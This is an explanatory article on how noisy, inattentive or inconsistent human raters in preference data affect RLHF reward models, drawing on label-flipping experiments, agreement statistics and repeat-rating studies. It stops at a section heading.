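# Noisy and inattentive raters in preference data for reward models

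## How comparisons train a reward model and how labels go wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. AI developers train it on comparisons. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training adjusts the model so that its scores fit tens of thousands of these picks. The developers then train a language model to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players on at most a few hours of human judgments, and within five years OpenAI and Anthropic had applied it to summaries and then to general-purpose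 assistants.

Developers use comparisons mostly for tasks that have no correct answer. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, gives the example of comparing two poems about a goldfish. Bad labels are hard to find in such tasks because, with no correct answer to check against, a careless vote for one poem looks exactly like a considered vote.

### From a click to a score

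*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) reproduces a pair of responses from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. A rater reads both responses to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, then clicks to choose between them. Response A is a 356-word discussion of factors to consider, and Response B is a 53-word answer that it depends on personal preference.

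The interface determines what raters can express. MultiPref's raters could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight. Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no tie option, and in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one inattentive ranking can put 36 doubtful labels into the data. According to Lambert, almost everyone ends up with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, whatever the interface.

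To turn such records into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If A has score r_A and B has score r_B, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The difference in scores equals the log odds of the choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. If the long necklace answer (A) scores 1.2 and the short one −1.0, the difference is 2.2, and the model predicts that 90% of choices go to A. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to both scores changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and the InstructGPT team set one by hand.

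Training adjusts the scores to minimise the logistic loss, which for each label is

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected).

When A's score is 2.2 higher than B's, the loss is 0.105 if the rater picks A and 2.30 if the rater picks B. Each label shifts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the other outcome, which is 0.1 when the rater picks A and 0.9 when the rater picks B. One label for B therefore shifts the scores as much as nine labels for A, and the scores stop changing when the predicted probability matches the share of labels each response receives. If 18% of the labels favour B instead of 10%, the fitted difference falls, whatever the reason for the extra votes.

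In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is the score minus a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the language model's output distribution has moved from where it started. Bai and colleagues set λ at only 0.001 and used the raw score as the reward, which they saw no good reason to do beyond precedent. With raw scores, the size of a score difference affects training as well as its sign, so label noise can do harm even when it doesn't reverse any rankings.

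*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, DPO, that applies the same logistic loss to the same labels but needs no separate reward model. DPO replaces each response's score with a constant times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the language model in training to its probability under the starting model. Bad labels therefore affect the language model directly.

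### Five things that look like noise

Four raters judged each pair in MultiPref. Suppose three pick the short necklace answer and one picks the long one. At least five different events could have caused the vote for the long one.

A rater may click A when they meant to click B, or choose without reading either response. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, attribute low-quality labels more to exhaustion and lack of expertise than to bad intent, and expect raters whom nobody checks to drift into random answers to save effort. Presentation can also bias a rater towards A because it appeared on the left or came first. Errors from slips and unread pairs tend to cancel out over many raters, but a shared habit of favouring the left does not, because it pushes every vote in the same direction.

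The rater may also have no real view on how long advice about necklaces should be, and click only because the interface requires a choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that such weak or absent preferences are common on the value-laden questions that matter most for alignment. Finally, the rater may prefer a thorough answer while the other three prefer a short one, and would choose the same way again next week. Of the five explanations, only this real disagreement carries information about differing values. A weak preference at least shows that little separates the two responses, whereas a label given without reading them carries information only about the rater.

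The remedy also depends on why raters disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting mistakes and clarifying guidelines when the cause is human or methodological error, but recording and analysing the disagreement when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. This advice is sensible if one can tell the two causes apart.

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, after setting aside cases where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. Three of the researchers read a sample of disputed pairs and assigned causes, often several to a pair. They cited verbosity in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an underspecified prompt in about a fifth of each. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual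 taste rather than rater error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites the work as showing that pure annotation error explains under a quarter of disagreement.

This seems to me-too-strong a reading of the evidence.

The taxonomy has a category for errors in the responses, such as invented facts, but none for raters who didn't read them. A disagreement caused by random choice on the necklace pair would be classified under verbosity because the two answers differ in length. The sorting therefore shows that most disputed pairs offer a reason to disagree, but not that the raters disagreed for that reason.

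*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows mathematically that when the labels on a pair split 50–50 and nobody has recorded who gave which label, the labels cannot reveal the cause of the split. Every rater may be answering at random. Half the population may firmly prefer A and the other half B. Or nobody may have a preference, and raters pick at random because they have to choose one. The labels have the same distribution in all three cases, so no statistical test on them can tell the cases apart at any sample size.

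Extra data can distinguish a firmly divided population from raters who answer at random or have no preference. If the same people judge each pair twice, we can compare how often two different raters contradict each other with how often one rater contradicts their own earlier answer. In the firmly divided population, these rates are 50% and zero; in the other two situations, both are 50%. The gap between the rates isolates the lasting disagreement between people. An option to abstain then separates random answers from absent preferences. The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given who the rater is. It also leaves out the effect of presentation: someone who always clicks on the left would appear to have firm views if the responses stayed in the same positions. Most public data allow neither comparison. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that the major preference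 datasets hold only a single rater's label or one consensus label per pair.

### Two models of a careless rater

Researchers who want to put a number on carelessness mostly use one of two formulas. In the coin-flip mixture, which Liu, Wang and colleagues adopt, a rater judges a share η of comparisons with care and flips a coin on the rest. The share η is the rater's attentiveness. If a careful rater would choose A with probability p, then

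P(choose A) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2).

The temperature model instead multiplies the score difference by a number β between 0 and 1:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B)).

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents both models. Each reduces to the careful rater when its parameter (η or β) is 1 and to coin flips when it is 0. Between those values, their predictions generally differ. The table uses η = 0.8 and sets β = 0.69 so that the models agree on a comparison with p = 0.90. Log odds are in brackets.

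| Careful rater | Coin-flip mixture, η = 0.8 | Temperature model, β = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (0.41) | 0.58 (0.32) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| 0.90 (2.20) | 0.82 (1.52) | 0.82 (1.52) |
| 0.99 (4.60) | 0.892 (2.11) | 0.96 (3.17) |
| 0.999 (6.91) | 0.899 (2.19) | 0.992 (4.77) |

Coin flips shrink the log odds of clear preferences most. The close call in the top row keeps about four fifths of its log odds, while the comparison at 0.99 loses more than half. No comparison can have a probability above 0.90, because a tenth of all labels are coin flips that landed on the wrong side. The temperature model has no such ceiling and shrinks the log odds of every comparison by the same 31%.

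Proportional shrinkage is fairly benign. The Bradley–Terry model still holds, with smaller scores, and in reinforcement learning the effect is the same as that of a larger KL penalty, which developers tune anyway. Coin flips break the model. Suppose A beats B by 2.20 in log odds and B beats C by 2.20, so A beats C by 4.39. With η = 0.8, the first two log odds each shrink to 1.52, which adds up to 3.03, but comparing A with C directly gives only 2.09. No set of scores reproduces all three numbers, and more data of the same kind will not help.

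The mixture describes raters who click without reading, since they get easy comparisons wrong as often as hard ones. The temperature model is closer to how people skim, catching glaring differences but missing subtle ones. Raters probably do some of both. Neither formula covers a habit of favouring the response on the left.

### What early projects assumed and measured

Papers report noise on two scales, and the difference is a factor of two. A coin-flip label matches the careful label half the time by luck. The flip rate ε, the share of labels that are the reverse of the careful label, is therefore

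ε = (1 − η)/2.

If 20% of labels are coin flips, about 10% of labels are wrong, because a coin flip picks the wrong option half the time. Christiano and colleagues built into their training loss a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, which is equivalent to a 5% flip rate. They did this because people err at some constant rate that doesn't fall to zero even when the options differ greatly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated raters, also used 10%, but as the chance of reversing the label, which is twice as much noise. They kept this slip rate separate from a temperature setting, so a simulated rater can have either fault or both. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets. A 20% rate would be equivalent to 40% of labels being coin flips if it counts flipped labels, but would mean that only 10% of labels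 are wrong if it counts coin flips.

These are assumptions or estimates. The early language-model projects directly measured agreement, which would be 50% if raters were purely guessing. For Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, rather than among the crowdworkers. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were an unrepresentative sample. They had selected workers for the quality of their writing, not their labels. The InstructGPT raters agreed more often. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had not taken the screening test did so 77.3% of the time.

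*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detail. Its raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also labelled, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the raters 77% of the time, so hiring experts would not obviously have helped. Taking the majority of three raters' labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that some of the errors were independent and averaged out. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, though discussion can both correct mistakes and produce conformity. The project still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could cover more of them.

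We can infer little about carelessness from agreement rates alone. For example, InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if all raters were careful but split 84 to 16 on every comparison. They would also agree 73% of the time if every comparison had an obvious answer but each rater flipped a coin on 32% of them.

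## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Agreement rates do not show how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Experimenters can instead add a known number of wrong labels, train as usual, and see what changes. Papers that do this use "50% noise" to mean quite different amounts of label corruption, so the rates below are flip rates (the share of labels reversed) unless otherwise noted.

### Margins shrink before accuracy falls

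In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models for one pass over the data. The reward models started from either DeBERTa-v3-base (a text encoder with 86 million parameters, five random seeds per condition) or Gemma-2-2B (a language model with 2 billion parameters, three seeds per condition). Wu tested them all on the same 8,552 pairs, with unaltered labels.

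Wu tracked two measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen response higher. The mean margin is the average of the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. From a fitted curve, Wu estimates that the margin halves at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy hardly moved over the same range:

| Labels swapped | Total flip rate if 10–15% were already wrong | Accuracy lost (points) |
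|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18–22% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 26–29% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 34–36% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 17.4 |

The middle column matters because some labels were already wrong before any were swapped. Wu estimates this share at 10–15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. If a share e was already wrong and the experimenter swaps a share s, the total share wrong is e + s − 2es, since swapping a wrong label corrects it. DeBERTa's margin halved when 23–26% of all labels were wrong, and Gemma's when 36–38% were. The 10–15% estimate may be too low. If every pair had one right answer and both groups erred equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 24% of the time.

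Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are implausible given a trained classifier's predictions. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF but 3.6% of HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset. The 39% is probably not a flip rate, because it covers 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs. The classifier apparently scored each response separately, so Cleanlab could flag a poor response labeled as preferred even if the other response in the pair was worse.

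### Why accuracy misses the damage

Random flips at a rate ε have the same effect as the coin-flip mixture with η = 1 − 2ε. They pull every choice probability towards 1/2 but, as long as ε is below one half, never past it. With unlimited labels on every pair, the majority would still favour the right response even at 40% flips, and accuracy need not fall. But flips do shrink the margin. At 30% flips, the log odds of a 0.90 preference drop from 2.20 to 0.66. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drop because it depends only on which response ranks higher.

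Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, saw this pattern across four datasets. As more labels were flipped, the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5 instead of crossing it. In Wu's models, confident correct predictions fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none when half the labels were swapped, while confident mistakes did not increase.

Real datasets are limited, so accuracy does eventually fall as the flip rate ε rises. Flips multiply the votes' average margin from 50–50 by 1 − 2ε, while the sampling error stays about the same. On a close pair, it therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² noisy labels to provide as much information as one clean label. That is 1.6 labels at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The number rises fastest at high flip rates, which would explain why so many published curves look flat up to 30% and then drop.

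Accuracy also misses changes that cancel out. With 10% of training labels swapped, Wu's DeBERTa models ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the models trained without swaps. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would happen between any two training runs. Some of the "right" answers must also be wrong, because the test labels came from the same crowdworkers as the training labels. Statistical tests can detect even 10% swaps by comparing several corrupted models with several clean ones, but a developer who has only the corrupted data can't train clean models for the comparison.

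The mixture doesn't fully explain Gemma's 32.6%, because it halves the log odds of a near-tie at 25% flips and those of clearer preferences at even lower rates. One pass over the data may have left even the unswapped Gemma short of its full margins, which would make the noisy models look better by comparison. The fitted curve is also uncertain in this region because Wu trained no models between 30% and 50% swaps.

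### Does a smaller margin matter?

Halving every score difference would do little harm by itself, because developers commonly rescale rewards before training, which undoes a uniform shrinkage. Without rescaling, it could slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), who rescaled rewards in their own experiments, prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model barely separates the responses a language model is likely to write, however accurately it orders them. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so halving all differences, which quarters the variance, raises the bound by about 60%. Rescaling can't undo uneven shrinkage, which occurs because flipped labels compress clear preferences more than close ones. It also magnifies estimation error along with the signal.

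Best-of-N selection takes the response with the highest reward-model score out of N generated by a language model, so it depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each corrupted model to select from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and used the scores from the model trained with 0% of labels swapped as the "gold" scores. That model's own selections gained 0.335 points of gold score over a random response. The gain shrank as swaps increased and was effectively zero at 50%, so the orderings had deteriorated too.

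The corrupted models' own scores rose with N in every condition, including the one trained on pure noise. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. The rise is unavoidable because the maximum of 64 scores is never lower than the maximum of the first 32. A developer who watches only the reward model's score during selection will therefore see apparent progress whatever the labels were like. The test is limited because the 0% model, which provides the gold score, was trained on the same noisy data and has its own biases. The gold score therefore measures how closely a corrupted model's preferences match the uncorrupted model's, which is not quite the same as quality.

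Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, with GPT-5 as an outside judge. Their uncorrected reward models picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared each pick with the language model's default response. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the pick won. HH is the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, and TL;DR is a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

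| Reward model and data | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 |

Flipping the first 20% of labels lowered performance by 2 to 8 points, and flipping another 20% lowered it by a further 7 to 13. With Qwen on HH, selecting with the reward model trained on 40% flipped labels did worse than not selecting at all. DPO's performance fell by 5 to 9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 16 to 19 with 40%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise found that DPO was among the methods whose accuracy fell fastest.

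*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) had already measured this curve in finer steps. It treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, so its 0% noise condition contained no wrong labels, and used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model. The win rate was how often the reward model scored the trained model's output above the starting model's. Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45% and did harm only at 50%. Strengthening the KL penalty did not repair the damage and sometimes made it worse.

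### Half the labels at random

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like much greater robustness. The team used HelpSteer2, where raters give each pair one of seven grades, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). The team replaced a share of the grades with random ones, trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting data, and tested the models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public collections of pairs with known better responses. The models kept most of their accuracy even with half the grades replaced.

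A random grade is not a reversed one, however. Of the seven grades, three fall on the correct side, three on the wrong side and one is a tie. If a tie counts as half an error, the flip rate is half the share replaced:

| Grades replaced | Reversed | Turned into ties | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
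| 50% | 21% | 7% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

So the 50% row should be compared with Wu's 20% and 30% swaps rather than Wu's 50%. Both benchmarks also measure accuracy, whereas the alarming figure in Wu's study was the margin. The accuracy losses are fairly similar as a share of each model's above-chance accuracy. Wu's DeBERTa lost 14% of its above-chance accuracy at 20% swaps and 26% at 30%. At an equivalent flip rate of 25%, the Llama model lost 25% on RewardBench and 16% on RM-Bench. These figures can be explained without assuming that the larger model is more robust, but the data, tests and training differ too much to rule that out. For example, Afsharrad and colleagues used a loss that learns the boundaries between grades, which may reduce the effect of the noise.

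The small differences in the table are not very reliable. The same study also moved grades up or down by one step, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. RewardBench scores ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 with no consistent trend as more grades were moved, and the model trained with every grade moved scored highest. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore explain much of the drop to 0.804 in the 25% row.

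Other comparisons of model sizes gave mixed results. Shen and colleagues trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters and concluded that performance holds until 30–40% of labels are flipped. On HH-RLHF at 30% flips, their 350-million-parameter model kept 89% of its best accuracy, while the base 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept only 79%. These percentages make the models look better than they are, because guessing already scores 50%. If the larger model's best accuracy was around 70%, its accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing. In Wu's study, however, the larger model did better. None of these experiments corrupted the training labels of a reward model with more than 8 billion parameters, and Wu notes that production models typically have 7 to 70 billion or more.

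### Which labels are wrong

Wu also kept the share of swapped pairs at 30% and changed which pairs were swapped. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, but swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both architectures. After the small-margin swaps, DeBERTa ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained without swaps, almost as many as the 44% after random swaps of half the data. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close calls.

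This result is surprising, and the explanation doesn't fit the logistic loss, which gives the most weight to labels with the lowest probability under the model. A reversed label has a weight of 0.9 on a pair where the model gives A a 90% chance of being preferred, but only about 0.5 on a close pair. Reversing a preference of 0.90 moves its log odds from 2.20 to −2.20, while reversing one of 0.55 moves them only from 0.20 to −0.20. By this reasoning, swapping the labels on the clearest pairs should do by far the most harm.

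Wu doesn't say which model's margins were used to sort the pairs or whether their sign counted. If the sign counted, the lowest margins belong to pairs where the model disagrees with the label, and swapping those should help. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) judged most of the 10% of pairs with the lowest average margins to be mislabelled, and flipping them improved the reward model. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every pair to which a model gave a negative margin, a quarter of HH-RLHF and a fifth of TL;DR, and DPO did better on the flipped data.

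Even if the sign of the margin was ignored, a small margin can mean two things. People may find the responses equally good, or the model may have failed to learn a difference that people see clearly, such as a subtle factual error. Reversing every label in the second group would consistently teach the model the wrong preference on the distinctions it finds hardest. That might explain part of Wu's result, but the result would then concern pairs that are hard for the model rather than pairs that people find close. Sorting the pairs by how many of several raters agreed would distinguish these cases. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so the test needs other data.

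Two experiments that used an independent standard of closeness found nothing so dramatic. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with errors that became more likely as the true scores drew together, and found that the two did about the same harm at equal flip rates. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label 300,000 pairs, once by always choosing the higher score and once by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The random draws changed 33.6% of the labels, mostly on close pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on each version and tested them with best-of-N selection from up to 8,192 responses. With both sets of labels, the highest true reward reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Noisy labels could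 still give a lower reward at every dataset size, because this result describes only the shape of the growth. But the reward kept growing as noisy data was added, which would hardly have happened if errors on close pairs had nearly destroyed the signal.

These errors come from random draws, which can make the labels on a close pair as bad as coin flips but no worse, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. A rater who stops reading produces coin flips, so Wu's targeted swaps are better evidence about systematic error than about inattention.

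Response length is an obvious candidate for such an error. In Wu's models, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels swapped to 0.29 with 30% swapped. A plausible reason is that a model needs fewer good labels to pick up on length than to recognise accuracy or tact. The paper's main text also reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39 at 50% swaps, but this mixes two measures, because 0.39 is a rank correlation. The ordinary correlation at 50% swaps was 0.15. The high rank correlation is still odd, because labels swapped half the time carry no information about length. The preference for longer responses must have come from the network or the training procedure.

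Far fewer wrong labels are enough to harm a model when the errors depend on response length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with DPO on Anthropic's data. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3%, and randomly flipping 40% lowered it to 57.0%. Flipping 10% based on response length lowered it to 51.7%. The model learns a rule from flips that depend on length, and more data of the same kind only makes that rule easier to learn.

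## Whether raters repeat their own choices

In the experiments above, the researchers knew how many labels they had reversed. A developer with ordinary preference data doesn't know this, but can show raters a comparison they have already judged and see whether they choose the same response again. Repeat agreement is the share of repeated comparisons on which they do.

### Running a repeat test

The second judgment should be independent of the first, so the developer hides the first answer and waits long enough for the rater to forget it. The developer also shuffles which response appears on the left, so that a habit of clicking left isn't mistaken for a consistent preference.

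Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings, and preferably holding the second in a separate session. For a thorough retest, they suggest repeating 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks. A longer delay isn't always better, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and in the results a change of mind looks the same as a lapse.

One recommended minimum is 15–20 repeated comparisons per rater. That is enough to catch someone who guesses throughout, since they would have only a 0.6% chance of matching 16 or more of 20 earlier answers, but too few to rank ordinary raters. A rater who matches 16 of 20 could plausibly have a long-run rate anywhere from 58% to 92%, and reliably telling an 80% rater from a 90% rater takes about 200 repeats each. A small repeat test is more useful for judging how consistent a whole pool of raters is.

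### What 68% agreement could mean

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one of the most direct repeat tests on chatbot responses. The study was about whether people like a chatbot to use stored facts about them. Participants compared two responses to one of their own queries, one written with access to such facts and one without. They answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

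| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model repeat agreement with two quantities: attentiveness η, and careful disagreement δ, the chance that a careful rater's second label is a fresh guess. This gives

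repeat agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

If careful raters never waver, δ is 0 and 68% agreement implies η = 0.36, so the participants would have judged just over a third of the comparisons with care. This formula assumes that a rater is careful on both showings of a comparison or on neither. If lapses occur independently on each showing, η² replaces η, and the same 68% implies η = 0.60.

Raters who never lapse can also repeat their own choices only 68% of the time. Suppose a careful rater picks their preferred response with probability 0.8, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a score difference of 1.39. The chance that two such choices match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In the formula, this rater has η = 1 and δ = 0.64.

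The split by strength favours this second reading. People who click without reading have no obvious reason to be more consistent after "much better" than after "slightly better". Yet with δ = 0, the formula gives η = 0.48 for "much better" answers and 0.17 for "slightly better" ones, so no single level of attentiveness fits both. Close calls easily explain the difference. However, the evidence is weak. In a sample this small, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Careless raters may also prefer "slightly better" because it commits them to less, which would concentrate their random choices in that group.

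Ties complicate the calculation further because a repeat counts as agreement only if the participant prefers the same response twice. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" therefore seems to count as disagreeing. Ties made up 18% of the study's main judgments. If they were equally common on the repeats, over half of the 24 disagreements would be ties rather than reversals. Guessing would then produce 41% agreement instead of 50%, and the implied η would rise from 0.36 to 0.46.

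The study also trained a reward model that predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, which the researchers describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. But a model's accuracy can exceed repeat agreement, because repeat agreement compares two noisy answers, while a prediction has to match only one. If every comparison were equally unstable, a model could reach 85% accuracy even with 73.9% repeat agreement. The maximum would be as low as 74% only if people were certain about some comparisons and chose at random on all the others.

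### Easy and hard choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence that inattention alone doesn't explain why people change their choices. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In their second study, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the sides randomly switched. Three of these pairs had an obvious answer and three were controversial.

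For each pair, the researchers measured how often each person gave the answer that person chose more often. The averages were 99.0–99.6% on the obvious pairs and 85.8–87.9% on the controversial ones. Allowing for the spread between people, the figures for controversial pairs imply that two answers from the same person to the same pair would match roughly 80% of the time.

Random answers to a fixed share of all questions can't explain this difference, because they would have made choices on the obvious pairs less stable too. Those choices were 99% stable, so people could have answered only about 2% of them at random. Misclicks also explain little. People had to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

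Skimming is harder to rule out, since it would also make answers less consistent on close pairs than on obvious ones. But people took longer over the controversial pairs, averaging about 9 to 10 seconds, compared with 7.5 to 8 for the others. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar test on 404 people who had passed every attention check. On average they changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and more often on pairs that were hard by their own standards. Slower answers tended to be less stable, the opposite of what one would expect from skimmers.

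Some of the instability probably came from people changing how they decided. Keswani's team fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the less the two models matched. Random error should be as large after one day as after ten. Some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, perhaps because their judgment had become more settled or because they were bored with the task.

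Interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) about the same kind of choice suggest how such changes happen. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. A third came to treat the hours a patient could work as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. These participants were clearly paying attention but were still working out what they thought.

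In the kidney choices, a rater can read two short lists of features in seconds. Comparing two long chatbot responses gives raters far more opportunity to skim, so inattention may play a larger part in preference data than these studies suggest.

### Ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful prompts are. They used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

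These are ratings, not pairwise choices, so neither percentage is a flip rate. Someone who scores two responses 90 and 60 one week and 70 and 40 the next has lowered both scores by 20 points but still prefers the same response. But a shift of two points can reverse a close preference.

Both percentages also include some pairs whose scores should differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and a different response may deserve a different score. The PluriHarms observations all come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers considered only three of these pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for pupils' personal details and not just how a school records grades. In about 106 of the 240 observations counted as inconsistent, the rater agreed with the researchers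 and scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

A stricter, more informative count in the same paper includes only gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the others. That leaves 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6%.

In the PRISM results, 19.9% of all pairs were inconsistent, yet the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. Both figures can be correct because the first weights every pair equally and the second weights every rater equally. Suppose one person supplies 80 pairs, 8 of them inconsistent, and ten others supply two pairs each, with one inconsistent pair per person. Then 18% of all pairs are inconsistent, but the median rater is inconsistent on 50% of their own.

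Here, however, the two figures probably describe different sets of pairs. An appendix reports that the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits that larger pool much better. In PRISM, people score each of several models' answers to their opening message, so the larger pool probably consists mostly of different answers to one prompt. If so, the median is a poor measure of how often a typical person contradicts themselves.

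The share of repeats that count as inconsistent also depends on the threshold. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Each person repeated three pairs, at least 12 items later and with the responses in reverse order. Of the 24 repeated ratings, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. The researchers call this high stability. But one point is a quarter of the scale, equivalent to 25 points out of 100, so a 15-point rule would have counted 21–33% of these repeats as inconsistent, about as many as in PRISM and PluriHarms.

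### Missing opinions and improvised ones

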